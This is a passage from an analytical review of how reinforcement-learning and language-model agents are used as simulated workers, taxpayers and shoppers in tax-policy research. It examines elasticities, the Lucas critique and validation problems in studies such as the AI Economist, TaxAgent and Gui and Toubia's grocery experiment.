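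A different η would not solve this second problem. As long as each unit of effort lowers utility by the same amount, a worker loses nothing by doing it all at once. The designers would need each additional unit of effort within a year to lower utility by more than the last, as each additional hour does in the one-step economy.

### Why the measured response was only 0.87

Zheng and colleagues measured an elasticity of 0.87, which they round to 1 in one place. It is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of total income and the share of income kept after tax. With that elasticity, a 50% tax cuts total income by 45%, half the fall implied by the calculation above.

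Rebates explain little of the difference. Each of the four workers gets back a quarter of its own tax, so at a rate of 50% it keeps 62.5% of an extra coin instead of 50%, which weakens its response. But because the revenue goes back to the workers, as a group they have less need to work harder to replace lost income, which strengthens the response. With both effects included, total income falls by 87% when the tax rises from zero to 50%, as long as every worker still earns something. The average elasticity over that range is about 2.9.

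Physical limits probably matter more. In Zheng and colleagues' 2020 version of the game, which had the same η and effort costs, the most skilled of the four workers earned 22.2 coins per house and used 2.1 units of effort to build one. If wood and stone were free, this worker would gain from building until it had about 28,000 coins, which would take nearly 1,300 houses, but the game has only 1,000 steps. Wood and stone also aren't free, and an empty source has only a 1% chance of refilling at each step.

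A worker that already builds as fast as the materials allow may not slow down at all under a 10% tax. At a much higher rate, it may build far fewer houses than the materials allow. If so, the estimate of 0.87 averages small responses to low taxes and large responses to high ones, and would predict neither well. Training also rewards the workers for keeping some randomness in their actions, which may further weaken their response to taxes.

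### Why an elasticity of 3 worked best

Saez's formula needs an elasticity, and 0.87 was the obvious one to use. Zheng and colleagues also tried a range of other values, trained workers under the tax that each one produced, and compared the results. Welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3. (In the flat-tax formula for raising revenue, this would lower the rate from 53% to 25%.)

They attribute much of the mismatch to trade, which the formula ignores. A higher tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins applied only to the most skilled builder, but it also lowered the price of materials and the incomes of the two least skilled workers.

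The estimate of 0.87 already includes some of this effect, because the regression uses the total income of all four workers. If a tax leads to fewer houses, the total falls and the estimated elasticity rises. But the total doesn't identify which workers lost income, and the welfare measure gives the poorest workers the most weight. A top rate that reduces their sales therefore does more harm than the formula allows for. Using an elasticity of 3 lowers the tax rates, which offsets part of this error.

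This makes their explanation plausible, but it also means that 3 is the setting that best compensates for all the formula's errors, not a measurement of how strongly the workers respond. Trade is only one source of error. The formula describes a single tax period, while the game has ten and the workers can move income between them. Zheng and colleagues also point out in the 2020 version that they chose the formula's weights as if utility rose in proportion to money, which is not how these workers value coins. They tested each elasticity with only three training runs.

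The best-performing value of 3 is close to the calculated elasticity of 3.3. It may reflect the workers' true preferences, or the match may be a coincidence. Two further experiments would help to show which. If the best-performing value is higher than the measured one mainly because the workers trade, it should fall towards the measured one when they can't. If it is higher mainly because of their preferences, it should fall when the designers raise η to 0.5, which lowers the calculated elasticity to 1.

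Karten and colleagues also had to search, because they could not estimate a single elasticity for the tax brackets in American law. They varied the tax over a grid and kept the version with the highest welfare. This gives the formula a fair chance against a trained planner, but a real government couldn't search this way because it would have to try every version on its own population.

### Moving income between tax years

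The most skilled workers learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. This worked because the trained planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on the brackets on either side.

Suppose the tax rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 60% on the next 120 and 10% on anything above that. A worker that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 70 coins a year, or 140 in total. If it earns 40 in the first year and 260 in the second, it pays 4 and then 86, which saves 50 coins on the same total income. If rates only rise with income, a steady income is taxed least, and Zheng and colleagues did not see workers shift income between years in this way under the American federal rates.

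The utility function doesn't penalize these swings. A worker that builds nothing one year and twice the usual amount the next puts in the same total effort as one that works steadily. Its utility also doesn't fall in the year it builds nothing, because utility depends on accumulated coins and there is no rent to pay.

The result would be different with an effort cost like the one in the one-step economy. Suppose a worker with that kind of cost had settled on earning 150 coins a year in the example, with discomfort worth about 34 coins over the two years. Switching to 40 coins one year and 260 the other would save 50 coins of tax but add discomfort worth about 83 coins. A smaller swing, between 110 and 190, would still leave the worker about 4 coins ahead. The tax schedule therefore causes some shifting of income between years by itself, and the constant cost of effort makes the shift much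 larger.

The rules also let workers shift income between years. Income means coins received during the year, and a worker can gather materials in one year and build with them in the next. Some real taxpayers have a similar choice, such as a consultant who can send an invoice in December or January, or the executives who exercised their stock options early, in 1992. They change the date of a payment but do much the same work. Few employees could do two years' work in one, so a planner that learns from simulated workers will probably overestimate how much income wage earners would shift.

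### Relearning and the Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's argument about past data, the Lucas critique, implies for example that how much people save under generous state pensions is a poor guide to how much they would save after a large pension cut. The usual remedy is to model what people want and are able to do, which a reform should not change, and then work out how they would behave under each policy.

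Zheng and colleagues reasonably argue that workers who relearn under each tax avoid the problem. The income shifting is a good example, because a planner relying on a fixed elasticity would not have predicted it. Their planner was trained with workers who shifted income, and it still did better than the alternatives.

But the remedy works only if the model has people's wants and abilities right. If the tax in a one-step economy rises from 30% to 50%, workers cut their hours by 13% when the effort exponent is 3.5, but by 6.5% when it is 6. Both groups of workers relearn perfectly and so meet the standard that Zheng and colleagues set, yet at least one of the predictions is wrong.

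Relearning also can't produce a response that the model leaves out. *Income Taxes, Gross Hourly Wages, and the Anatomy of Behavioral Responses* (2025) studied a Danish tax reform and found an elasticity of about 0.52 for annual earnings. Most of that came from hourly wages, which had an elasticity of 0.37. The elasticity of hours was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. Wages may have responded because people changed jobs or worked towards a promotion. In Gather-Trade-Build, a worker's pay per house never changes during a game, so workers can't respond this way however long they train.

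The simulated workers may also adapt to taxes better than real people do. They practise under a huge range of taxes and see the current rates at every step, whereas real people may take years to adjust. A planner trained on fully adapted workers gets no information about the adjustment period, which a real government has to deal with.

### The trial with human players

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested their taxes on Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They put the players in groups of four in a version of the same world. Players played four five-minute games in random order: one with no taxes, one with American federal rates, one with rates from Saez's formula, and one with a schedule from the trained planner. Each person received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on the utility they achieved. The average payment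 was $11.26 for about half an hour.

The researchers had to simplify the game. They tried several ways for people to trade, but none was usable enough, so they removed trading. Walking and gathering no longer took any effort, and building a house cost 50% more. The screen also showed players how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax year.

Human players produced much less than the trained workers, so the researchers divided all the income thresholds by three to make sure that some players reached the upper tax brackets. Some players also blocked others' paths to wood and stone or trapped them in corners. The trained workers had not learned to do this, perhaps because they could profit from trading with the workers they would have blocked. Human players also improved with practice, so the researchers used only people who had already played at least one qualifying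 round.

The trial had two batches, one in which 58 people played 57 games and another in which 57 people played 68. The researchers dropped games in which the group earned less than 1,000 coins, leaving 51 games in the first batch and 60 in the second. In the first batch, the researchers multiplied equality by total income to compare the tax schedules. On this measure, the planner's schedule did significantly better than no taxes and about as well as Saez's formula and the federal rates. In the 2020 version, the trained planner had beaten the formula by 16% on the same measure with simulated workers. In the second batch, the planner's schedule did significantly better than all three alternatives on a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

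Dropping the low-income games is a weakness. The researchers did it because some players had lost their connection or weren't moving, which is a sensible reason to exclude a game. But a group might also earn little because a tax discouraged its members from building, an effect the trial was meant to detect.

The trial did not measure an elasticity, and its design makes it a poor test of the workers' preferences. The bonus depended on the designers' utility function, so players earned more by acting as if they had that function, whatever they thought about work and money in real life. To build another house, they gave up some of their bonus and spent a few seconds at the keyboard. The hint on the screen also made it much easier for them than for real taxpayers to work out whether extra work was worthwhile. The trial could therefore show whether people can follow the game's incentives, but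 not whether they would respond to a real tax as the simulated workers do.

Zheng and colleagues call the results encouraging but do not endorse the schedule for real use. In the 2021 version, which relies entirely on simulations, they warn that their simulated worlds leave out many of the opportunities, costs and decisions that real people face. They call for simulations calibrated to real data, and for wide consultation on how realistic a simulation must be before governments use it.

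### Later simulated economies

Since then, researchers have built reinforcement-learning economies with many more workers and closer ties to standard economic models. The simulator in *TaxAI* (2023) uses real data for calibration and can hold up to 10,000 households, which decide how much to work and save. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) describes training runs with up to 200,000 households. Large populations make averages less noisy and allow more variety, but they don't correct a utility function that makes every household too responsive.

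Calibration has mostly concerned other features of the economy. *JaxMARL-BC* varied how much households differ in the productivity of their capital, which brought the simulation closer to the data. That closer match does not establish how much the households would work after a tax rise.

Some newer papers check that behaviour moves in the right direction. In *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025), households work less as they become richer and more as they become more productive. In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), households weigh leisure and present spending against future earnings. These trade-offs are sensible, but they are not enough to establish that the size of the response is realistic, because a worker with an elasticity of 0.1 and one with an elasticity of 3 both work more when a tax falls.

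The size of workers' response matters a great deal for some simulated policies. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a universal basic income to TaxAI, with a planner that learns the payment and the taxes together. A basic income gives people money whether or not they work, so they may work less even if their wages and tax rates stay the same. How much less they work depends largely on how quickly the value they place on extra money falls as they have more of it, which is part of the utility function in these models.

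A model of Finland comes closest to practical use. In *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland*, Tanskanen (2025) trained simulated people to decide every three months, from age 18 to 75, whether to work, how many hours to work and when to retire. The model includes Finnish taxes and benefits in detail, and people who look for work don't always find it. For example, a low-paid man in his thirties who wants a full-time job has a 25% chance of getting one within three months.

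Utility in this model is the logarithm of a person's spending minus a penalty for working. The penalty for a 40-hour week is 0.705 for men and 0.490 for women. A single man without work who thinks only about the present and has no part-time option will take a 40-hour job only if it roughly doubles what he can spend. A woman in the same position will take it if she can spend 63% more. The man turns down a job that would let him spend 1.95 times as much as he can on benefits. After a 5% cut in benefits, the ratio rises to 2.05 and he accepts the job.

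Because utility is logarithmic in spending, a tax that took the same share of spending from people in and out of work would lower the utility of every option equally and leave their choices unchanged. This is the η = 1 case in the earlier formula, where the elasticity is zero. Finnish taxes and benefits don't work that way, so people in the model do respond, mainly because reforms change the gap between living on wages and living on benefits. Their response is therefore strongest on the extensive margin, the choice of whether to work.

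Tanskanen fitted the penalties and the chances of finding work to make the model reproduce employment in Finland, and it comes close for 2018 and 2019. He notes that a smaller penalty implies a stronger response, and that the smaller penalties for women agree with earlier Finnish evidence that women's decisions to work are more responsive than men's. But he doesn't report an elasticity. Because he fitted the penalties to employment levels, the size of the response to a reform still depends largely on the model's structure.

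Tanskanen then retrained the simulated people under the reforms of Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government, which cut unemployment and housing benefits and lowered income taxes. Their preferences stayed the same and only their behaviour changed, as the remedy for the Lucas critique requires. Employment in the model rose by the equivalent of 57,865 full-time workers, 45% more than the roughly 40,000 predicted by the Finnish finance ministry, which mostly used published elasticities. The true gap is probably larger, because the ministry's estimate, 44,100 when counted in people, includes 7,300 jobs from reforms that Tanskanen left out. However, he included one reform for which the ministry gave no figure.

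Tanskanen expects a model like his to predict a larger effect because it covers many ways a reform can affect employment, while each elasticity covers only one. That may be right, but the simulated people may respond too strongly. Among those in their twenties, the share of earnings-related unemployment spells that last less than six months rises from 65% to 90%. He suspects that this rise is too drastic and that his job-finding rates may need correcting. He averaged his results over 50 runs, so the difference between his forecast and the ministry's is unlikely to be random noise. Both figures are still forecasts, and comparing them can't show which is nearer to what Finns will do.

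## Language-model workers facing taxes and wages

A worker trained by reinforcement learning has a utility function, so researchers can estimate how it should respond to a tax before running the simulation. Language-model agents often lack one, so to find out how strongly they respond, researchers have to describe a tax or wage to them, change the number and compare the answers.

### A tax notch in the laboratory

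In a working draft from February 2026, DeBacker and Ghenis repeated the laboratory notch experiment with language models as the subjects. Each simulated subject decided 16 times how many hours to work, based on a prompt that described the tax and the hours available. After the eighth decision, the researchers either removed the notch or introduced it. Each group had 100 subjects.

Under the notched tax, 89% to 97% of the simulated subjects stayed below the 20-hour threshold, compared with 78% to 88% of people. Under flat taxes, the shares were almost the same, at 45% to 52% of simulated subjects and 46% to 54% of people. Replacing the notched tax with a flat one raised work by 9.5% among the simulated subjects and 8.3% among people, a difference that could be due to chance.

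Individual behaviour was less alike. People's hours varied from round to round, while the models repeated themselves and then changed abruptly at the reform. The tax schedule and the timing of the reform explain 81% of the variation in the models' work but only 25% of the variation in people's. Under flat taxes the models also worked nearly all their available hours, and people worked 85% to 93% of theirs. The prompt gave the models no reason to want free time, and a model doesn't get tired or bored. (This result is hard to square with the shares above. If every number of hours from 14 to 30 was equally likely, only 41% of subjects who worked all their hours would have ended up at 20 or fewer.)

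The experiment's two flat taxes, 25% and 50%, allow a rough check on how the models respond to an ordinary tax. Workers keep a third less of each dollar under the higher rate. With the elasticity of 0.33 that Chetty estimated for lasting changes in pay, people would work about 12% less. The models worked nearly all of their 30 available hours under both taxes, so their measured response was close to zero. The cap on hours may have hidden some of the response, because a subject who wanted to work 40 hours would work 30 under either tax.

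DeBacker and Ghenis use the same experiment to calculate an ETI of at least 0.53. They apply a formula for notches to the width of the range where extra work doesn't pay, which runs from 20 to 30 hours. But anyone who likes money and dislikes work will leave that range, even someone who would ignore every ordinary tax change. The models left it, which shows that they could do the arithmetic, but their ETI could still be anything from zero upwards. The draft also names GPT-4o-mini as the model in one table of laboratory results and GPT-4o in another.

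### The tax survey

The draft's better-known result comes from its survey, in which the engineer's marginal rate rises from 22% to 27%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced a mean ETI of 0.364, within the human range of 0.12 to 0.40. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, produced 1.280. GPT-4o's answers implied no response in 80.5% of cases, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4o-mini. DeBacker and Ghenis conclude that the larger model has learned sensible expectations about taxpayers from its training text, including the frictions that keep many of them from reacting.

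The two GPT-4o figures look less realistic when combined. If 80.5% of the answers contribute nothing to a mean of 0.364, the other 19.5% must have an average elasticity of about 1.87. An engineer with that elasticity would report 12% (about $11,000) less income after a five-point tax rise. The GPT-4o-mini agents who reacted averaged 1.32. GPT-4o's mean is lower because fewer of its agents react, even though those who do react more strongly than the smaller model's.

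Frictions alone don't explain this pattern. If one person in five adjusted fully and had Chetty's elasticity of 0.33, the average would be about 0.06, compared with 0.36 in the simulation. Chetty's figure is for hours, and taxable income can respond in more ways, but the gap is large. The difference would become important under a bigger reform. If a rise of 20 points made 60% of the simulated taxpayers react instead of 20%, with the same elasticity as before, the average would go from 0.36 to 1.12.

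It is also unclear whether the 80.5% don't react at all, because the answer "about the same" covers any change of up to 2%. An engineer with an ETI of 0.25 would report 1.6% less income, so she should choose that answer, and DeBacker and Ghenis would record her ETI as zero. If everyone in a simulated population had an ETI of 0.25, the human midpoint, this survey would therefore produce an ETI of zero and a non-response rate of 100%. The smallest ETI above zero that the scale can record is 0.94. Asking for the change to the nearest half per cent would distinguish a small response from none.

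A more basic problem is that the survey's results don't fit its stated design. DeBacker and Ghenis describe four incomes, two tax changes and two types of worker, with 50 repetitions of each combination. That makes 800 answers per model, but the regression for GPT-4o has 15,985 observations. The regression also estimates how the ETI varies with the size of the tax change, although every change in the design is five points. As a robustness check, they drop ETI values above 10 or below -10, which lowers the mean to 0.358 for GPT-4o and 1.195 for GPT-4o-mini. On the five-answer scale, no value could reach 3 in any federal tax bracket, so there should have been nothing to drop.

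The numbers may come from a different survey, with open-ended answers and tax changes of various sizes. The draft criticises that kind of survey because it encourages models to make up numbers. The 0.364 figure is promising, but its origin will remain uncertain until DeBacker and Ghenis publish the data behind each figure. The draft is also unfinished, with several percentages missing and one line that introduces the regression as coming "from your branch".

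DeBacker and Ghenis say in their draft that higher-income personas respond more, as many human studies have found, but their regression estimates suggest the opposite. In the simpler versions, the ETI falls by 0.06 for each additional $100,000 of income, with a standard error of 0.034. In a version that also lets the effect of income vary with the size of the tax change, the fall is about 0.045 for a five-point change. These estimates imply that the persona with $400,000 has an ETI 0.16 to 0.22 lower than the persona with $40,000. They are imprecise, and income explains almost none of the variation, so the safest reading is that the survey found no clear relationship. DeBacker and Ghenis also say that self-employed personas respond more than employees, which would be realistic, but the figures for this are among those missing.

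One pattern in the regression does resemble human behaviour. The estimated ETI rises with the size of the change, from about 0.34 for five points to 0.46 for ten, and Danish taxpayers also appeared more elastic when more money was at stake. If the result holds up in clean data, it would be a reason to test simulated taxpayers on reforms of several sizes rather than rely on a single average.

### Choosing between jobs

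Wages allow a cleaner comparison, because real job applicants in a field experiment made the same choice that researchers later gave to models. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais (2017) asked applicants for call-centre work to choose between two jobs with identical tasks. One was a standard 40-hour office job, and the other had a different arrangement, such as working from home or flexible hours. Mas and Pallais varied the pay of both, so an applicant might see $19 an hour for the office job and $16.50 for the job at home.

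In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave these choices to eight language models from families including GPT, Claude and Gemini. They used 29 pay gaps and repeated each choice several times. As the gap widened, people moved gradually from one job to the other, but the models switched abruptly.

This matters when predicting the effect of a wage. Suppose 1,000 applicants would each give up some pay to work from home, and the amounts are spread evenly between zero and $4 an hour. If the pay gap grows from $1.90 to $2.10, the job at home loses 50 of them. Now suppose all 1,000 would give up exactly $2. The average is the same, but the increase from $1.90 to $2.10 loses every applicant, while an increase from $1.00 to $1.20 loses none. A planner choosing a wage subsidy for the second group would find that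 raising it has no effect until the pay gap crosses $2, when all 1,000 applicants change their choice.

Saxena and colleagues tried prompts that describe different people, which might spread the answers out. They used another question, in which American households say how they would change their spending if their future earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. Even with 1,000 personas matched to real respondents, most language models bunched their answers too tightly. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, seven of the nine model set-ups scored between 1.22 and 2.47, worse than the 0.66 scored by choosing among the seven possible answers at random.

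Saxena and colleagues also tested decision models, a newer kind of AI model that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. The best of these reproduced the gradual shift between jobs, which makes them attractive for simulating labour supply, and they are much cheaper to run. However, Mas and Pallais found that 25% to 30% of applicants chose at random, and Saxena and colleagues corrected for this inattention before comparing the models with the applicants. A simulation that matches the corrected curve will therefore respond more strongly to pay than the real applicants did.

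*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a utility function is meant to describe. It asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer, where the stories differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model valued several features similarly to people. Its choices also predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

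The second result is weaker than it sounds, because a model can beat a real person at this test without having any of the variety that makes people respond gradually. If 60% of people prefer the first life in a pair, a model that always picks the first life is right about 60% of the time, while a randomly chosen person is right only 52% of the time, because people differ. The similar valuations are more useful evidence, since the value people put on income compared with working conditions helps determine how they respond to a wage. But they are stated preferences about whole lives, which are very different from decisions about how many hours to work after a 5% raise. Researchers have also begun to test models on real decisions about job offers, as in *HouseholdBench* (2026), where the model is given the lowest wage a person said they would accept.

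### Workers who follow a written utility function

In the *LLM Economist*, the simulation in which a language model sets taxes, Karten and colleagues gave each worker a formula to maximise. If ẑ is income after tax and rebate and l is weekly hours, then in the version without feelings about taxation

u = (ẑ^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) − ψ · l^δ

As before, η sets how quickly extra money loses its value. The number δ sets how fast work becomes more unpleasant as hours increase, and ψ how unpleasant it is overall. A worker can choose anything from 0 to 100 hours a week, with 40 as the default. Under a flat tax without rebates, a worker who follows this formula perfectly has an hours elasticity of

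(1 − η)/(δ − 1 + η)

Both of Zheng and colleagues' economies are special cases. Their one-step economy has η = 0 and δ = 3.5, which gives an elasticity of 0.4. Gather-Trade-Build has η = 0.23 and δ = 1, which gives an elasticity of about 3.3. Karten and colleagues don't report their values of η and δ, or any elasticity for their workers, so a reader can't tell from the paper whether the workers respond too much or too little.

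The language model mainly searches for the best number of hours, using the utility scores from its earlier choices. After the planner changes the tax, the workers take about 120 steps to settle. In *Simulating Tax Policy*, Kleiner (2025), one of the same researchers, checked the method in a closely related simulation with two workers and one planner. The language models reached the same outcome as an exhaustive calculation for perfectly rational players. This is a good test of whether the workers follow their utility function, but the better they do on it, the less their behaviour depends on what the model learned about people from its training text.

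The other version, in which dissatisfied workers lose utility, restores some of that knowledge and adds an artificial threshold. In one example, a simulated entrepreneur earning about $180,000 decides he will be satisfied as long as he keeps at least 65 cents of the next dollar and pays less than 25% of his income in tax. At his current marginal rate of 32% he keeps 68 cents, but at 36% he would keep only 64 and become dissatisfied. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket halves a worker's utility.

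A simulated worker who is penalized for being dissatisfied with his taxes may have a strong reason to cut his hours and drop into a lower bracket. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, entrepreneurs become dissatisfied beyond 50 hours a week because the extra income falls into a higher bracket. Real American taxpayers' incomes hardly bunch at most thresholds where the marginal rate rises, so this part of the simulation probably exaggerates their response. The penalty also counts in the planner's measure of welfare. The planner can therefore raise measured welfare by setting tax rates that avoid the thresholds for dissatisfaction, which a language model made up, even if nobody's hours change.

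Karten and colleagues did not compare their workers' responses to a tax with human data. The share of workers in each pre-tax income bracket stayed stable while the planner changed the rates, which they take as evidence that the workers were optimising coherently. But the shares would also stay stable if the workers barely responded to taxes. And because the brackets are wide, many workers could change their hours by 10% without changing bracket.

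### Which elasticity goes into the baseline

Karten and colleagues judged the language-model planner by comparing its taxes with those from Saez's formula. For workers without the satisfaction penalty, they started from the planner's tax schedule, changed the rates slightly and recorded how the workers' incomes reacted. A regression on these changes gave the elasticity for the formula. For workers with the penalty, they used the best schedule from their grid search instead.

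The schedules based on Saez produced higher welfare than the planner's both times. With the satisfaction penalty, the planner raised welfare by 93% over the American federal rates and the grid search raised it by 114%. Without the penalty, the planner set lower rates than the formula did in every bracket. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract to improve on Saez, but their results contradict this. In the discussion, they more accurately describe the planner as coming within 10% to 35% of the Saez optimum, which is a respectable result for a system that learns only from trying out taxes.

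Kleiner got the opposite result, with the language-model planner beating the formula. His formula used the elasticities that Gruber and Saez had estimated for real American taxpayers with low, middle and high incomes, but he tested the resulting taxes on simulated workers. If those workers respond more or less strongly than real taxpayers, the formula's elasticities are wrong for them, while the planner can learn from their responses. The two simulations differ in other ways, so the choice of elasticity may not be the whole explanation, but Kleiner could test it by measuring his workers' elasticity and running the formula again.

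A government would be applying the tax to real people, so Gruber and Saez's estimates would be the relevant ones, and the planner would have been trained on the wrong population. A planner can win the comparison in a simulation because it has adapted to behaviour that real taxpayers don't share.

### Matching the patterns of a whole economy

Other researchers have put language-model households into simulations with prices, wages, savings and interest rates. An early example is EconAgent, which Nian Li and colleagues published in 2024. Hao and Xie (2025) write in *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis* that a single language model plays all of EconAgent's households, which differ only in the economic circumstances given in their prompts. Karten and colleagues credit EconAgent with reproducing key macroeconomic indicators. Matching these indicators is a useful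 check on a simulated economy, but a simulation can match them even if its households respond to taxes in the wrong way.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the equations for a simulated economy of 50 households that runs for 120 months. Each month a language model generates a number from 0 to 1 for each household's willingness to work. A household that works supplies 168 hours. Total output is the sum of those hours multiplied by a fixed productivity, and unemployment is the share of households that don't work.

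Output and unemployment therefore move in opposite directions by definition. If the number of households at work falls from 48 to 45, unemployment rises from 4% to 10% and output falls by 6.25%. Real economies show a similar pattern in recessions, but this simulation would reproduce it with any employment elasticity. To cause this fall in employment, the gain from working would have to drop by about 6% if the elasticity were 1, and by nearly half if it were 0.1. A chart of output against unemployment would look the same in both cases, but a planner would need very different taxes.

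Under similar rules, prices and wages rise by a random percentage when demand exceeds supply and fall when supply exceeds demand. The researchers set the maximum change. The amount of inflation a shortage causes therefore depends partly on these settings, so a realistic inflation rate is weak evidence that the simulated households behave like real ones. Wang and colleagues report inflation of around 8% and unemployment between 2% and 5% under their planner, and consider both healthy.

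To validate an elasticity using economic patterns, researchers would need a pattern that depends on it, such as the change in employment after a particular country's tax reform. They would also have to keep that reform out of the data used to build the simulation. Wang and colleagues don't compare any of their simulated households' responses with human data.

One of their results should have prompted such a comparison. When they ran the economy without taxes or redistribution, unemployment exceeded 10%, several points higher than under any of the tax systems. In the model, this means households chose to work less when they kept everything they earned. Real people usually work a little more when they keep more of their pay. Possible explanations include high earners becoming rich enough to stop working, or households reacting to the unstable prices in that run. Wang and colleagues treat the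 result as an advantage over traditional models, which often assume that free markets work well. Before accepting that, one would want to change only the tax rate and see whether employment rises or falls.

The prompt also makes taxes far more noticeable than they are in life. One simulated worker, Adam Mills, is a 58-year-old newspaper deliverer in San Antonio. Before he decides whether to work, the prompt lists last month's seven tax rates and this month's, and includes an instruction to pay attention because they may have changed. A real worker in his position might not know his tax bracket. This may make the simulated response larger, although given the no-tax result, it cannot be assumed that the response even has the right sign.

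This simulation also compares the planner with Saez's formula, and here the planner does better from about the fortieth month. Wang and colleagues do not report the elasticity they used. The formula for the general tax schedule, as printed in their appendix, also gives higher rates when people respond more strongly, the reverse of Saez's result. This may be a typing error that never affected the program. But the researchers attribute the formula's poor performance to the higher rates it produced for lower incomes, and without the elasticity and the correct equation, readers cannot check whether Saez's formula itself was responsible.

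Some simulations restrict the response even more directly. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), which studies how opinions spread among 20 simulated households, limits the amount of work to three preset ranges (4 to 5, 5 to 6 or 6 to 7 units). Moving up one range means working about a fifth more. With an elasticity of 0.33, a 5% raise would increase real people's hours by less than 2%, so these households can only respond far too much or hardly at all. This would be a serious flaw in a study of taxes, though it matters little in a study of opinions.

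Hao and Xie studied saving instead of work, using a tax on interest as their test case. They gave five language models a utility function and asked them to divide their spending between working life and retirement. DeepSeek-V3 came within 5% of the mathematically best answer about 91% of the time, and Llama-3.1-405B did so about 4% of the time. Hao and Xie then assigned the models to educational groups, using the models' differing abilities to represent differences between people. This is an inventive way to get variety, but they judged the models against a formula, and a model that makes large mistakes doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as a person with little schooling. They acknowledge that the assignment is not yet scientifically rigorous.

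### Wages and prices in a simulated town

A tax or subsidy also affects people indirectly, through the wages and prices that businesses set in response. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, in Nepal, with 100 language-model agents. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those that owned businesses could set prices and wages. The program tracked every rupee, so the researchers could follow money between agents.

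Tourist arrivals were set at rates from one every two hours to six an hour. Business revenue was 4.6 times higher at the highest rate than at the lowest, because 50% more businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance, and fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed the price of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale, whether tourists were scarce or plentiful.

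In a real tourist town, a boom of this size would probably raise some prices and make owners compete for staff. Regmi and colleagues note that textbook economics predicts the same, but they don't compare the simulated wages and prices with data from a real town. They also avoid calling the agents irrational. Agents changed a price about 18 times in some 28,000 actions, so the owners may not have considered it. Reminding owners in the prompt that they could raise wages might have changed the result, but the researchers did not try this.

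If a planner tested a tourist tax in this town, it would probably find that business owners bear the entire cost, because wages hardly depend on revenue. In a real town, some of the cost might reach workers through lower pay or fewer shifts. In that case, the planner would recommend a tax that hurts workers more than its test showed.

Regmi and colleagues compared one response with human figures. They gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents and followed the money for 13 simulated days. The agents still held 96.7% of it at the end. Two separate estimates of the share they spent were 3% to 4%, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The researchers cite 20% to 50% as the typical range for human households.

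The simulated people clearly spent too little, though the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Studies of American tax rebates usually measure spending over about three months, while the agents had only 13 days to spend their windfall. They also had little to spend it on. Food is the only purchase among the economic actions that Regmi and colleagues list, and people who receive a month's extra money don't eat several times as much. A real household might also repair a roof or pay off a debt.

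Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers measured. When they switched from Qwen3.8-27B to gpt-oss-20b in the same town with the same residents, median wealth fell by 23%, and 62% more agents moved up or down between fifths of the wealth distribution. Some of the difference between the models comes from competence, since gpt-oss-20b's attempts at economic actions failed about twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but with only six pairs of runs, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. DeBacker and Ghenis also found that the choice of model mattered in their survey, where two models from the same company differed by a factor of three and a half. A researcher who switches to a newer model therefore has to measure the response again, even if every prompt stays the same.

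## Language-model shoppers facing prices

Simulated shoppers are easier to check than simulated taxpayers because researchers can show people and a model the same product at the same price and compare the answers. The most thorough such comparison covered 40 products, and the model's answers differed from people's in both direction and size.

### Forty products at eleven prices

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) took the 40 leading categories of packaged goods in American shops and chose a popular product in each from Walmart's website, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $8.26 or a dozen eggs at $3.18. They tested each product at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20%. They told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer in a grocery store, gave it the product and the price, and asked whether it would buy. They collected 50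 answers for each product at each price, or 22,000 in total, and treated the share of "purchase" answers as the probability of buying.

They also asked 1,000 people recruited to represent the American population the same question. Each person saw all 40 products, each at one randomly chosen price. The researchers excluded nine people under rules they had registered in advance, which left about 90 human answers for each product at each price.

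People were less likely to buy as the price rose, but the model's average curve was an inverted U, with simulated shoppers most likely to buy at middling prices. The curve kept its shape when the researchers left out the price of zero, so the drop at low prices isn't fully explained by free groceries, which are probably rare in the model's training text. A planner who relied on the low-price part of the curve would conclude that subsidising a product reduces its sales.

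### What else changes with the price

When an experimenter shows a real shopper a higher price, nothing else about her changes, including what she paid last week and what the rival brand usually costs in her local shop. For a simulated shopper, the model generates these details with the new price already in the prompt, so they can vary with that price.

Gui and Toubia tested whether changing a product's price also changed other details of the shopping scenario, which they left blank for the model to fill in. When they raised the price, the model filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and the competing brand, and a later expiry date. In a longer questionnaire, the shopper's purchase history also varied with the price.

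These associations are realistic. Expensive shops charge more for most things, and shops often mark down food that is about to expire. Knowing this would help someone guess from a price tag what kind of shop it came from. But anyone who sets a price or a tax needs to know what happens when only that price changes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they need P(purchase | do(price)), where "do" means that someone set the price from outside, rather than P(purchase | price), the probability of a purchase given the price observed. The prompt can be read as a request for either, and because the model learned mostly from descriptions of ordinary life, its output may well reflect the probability given the observed price.

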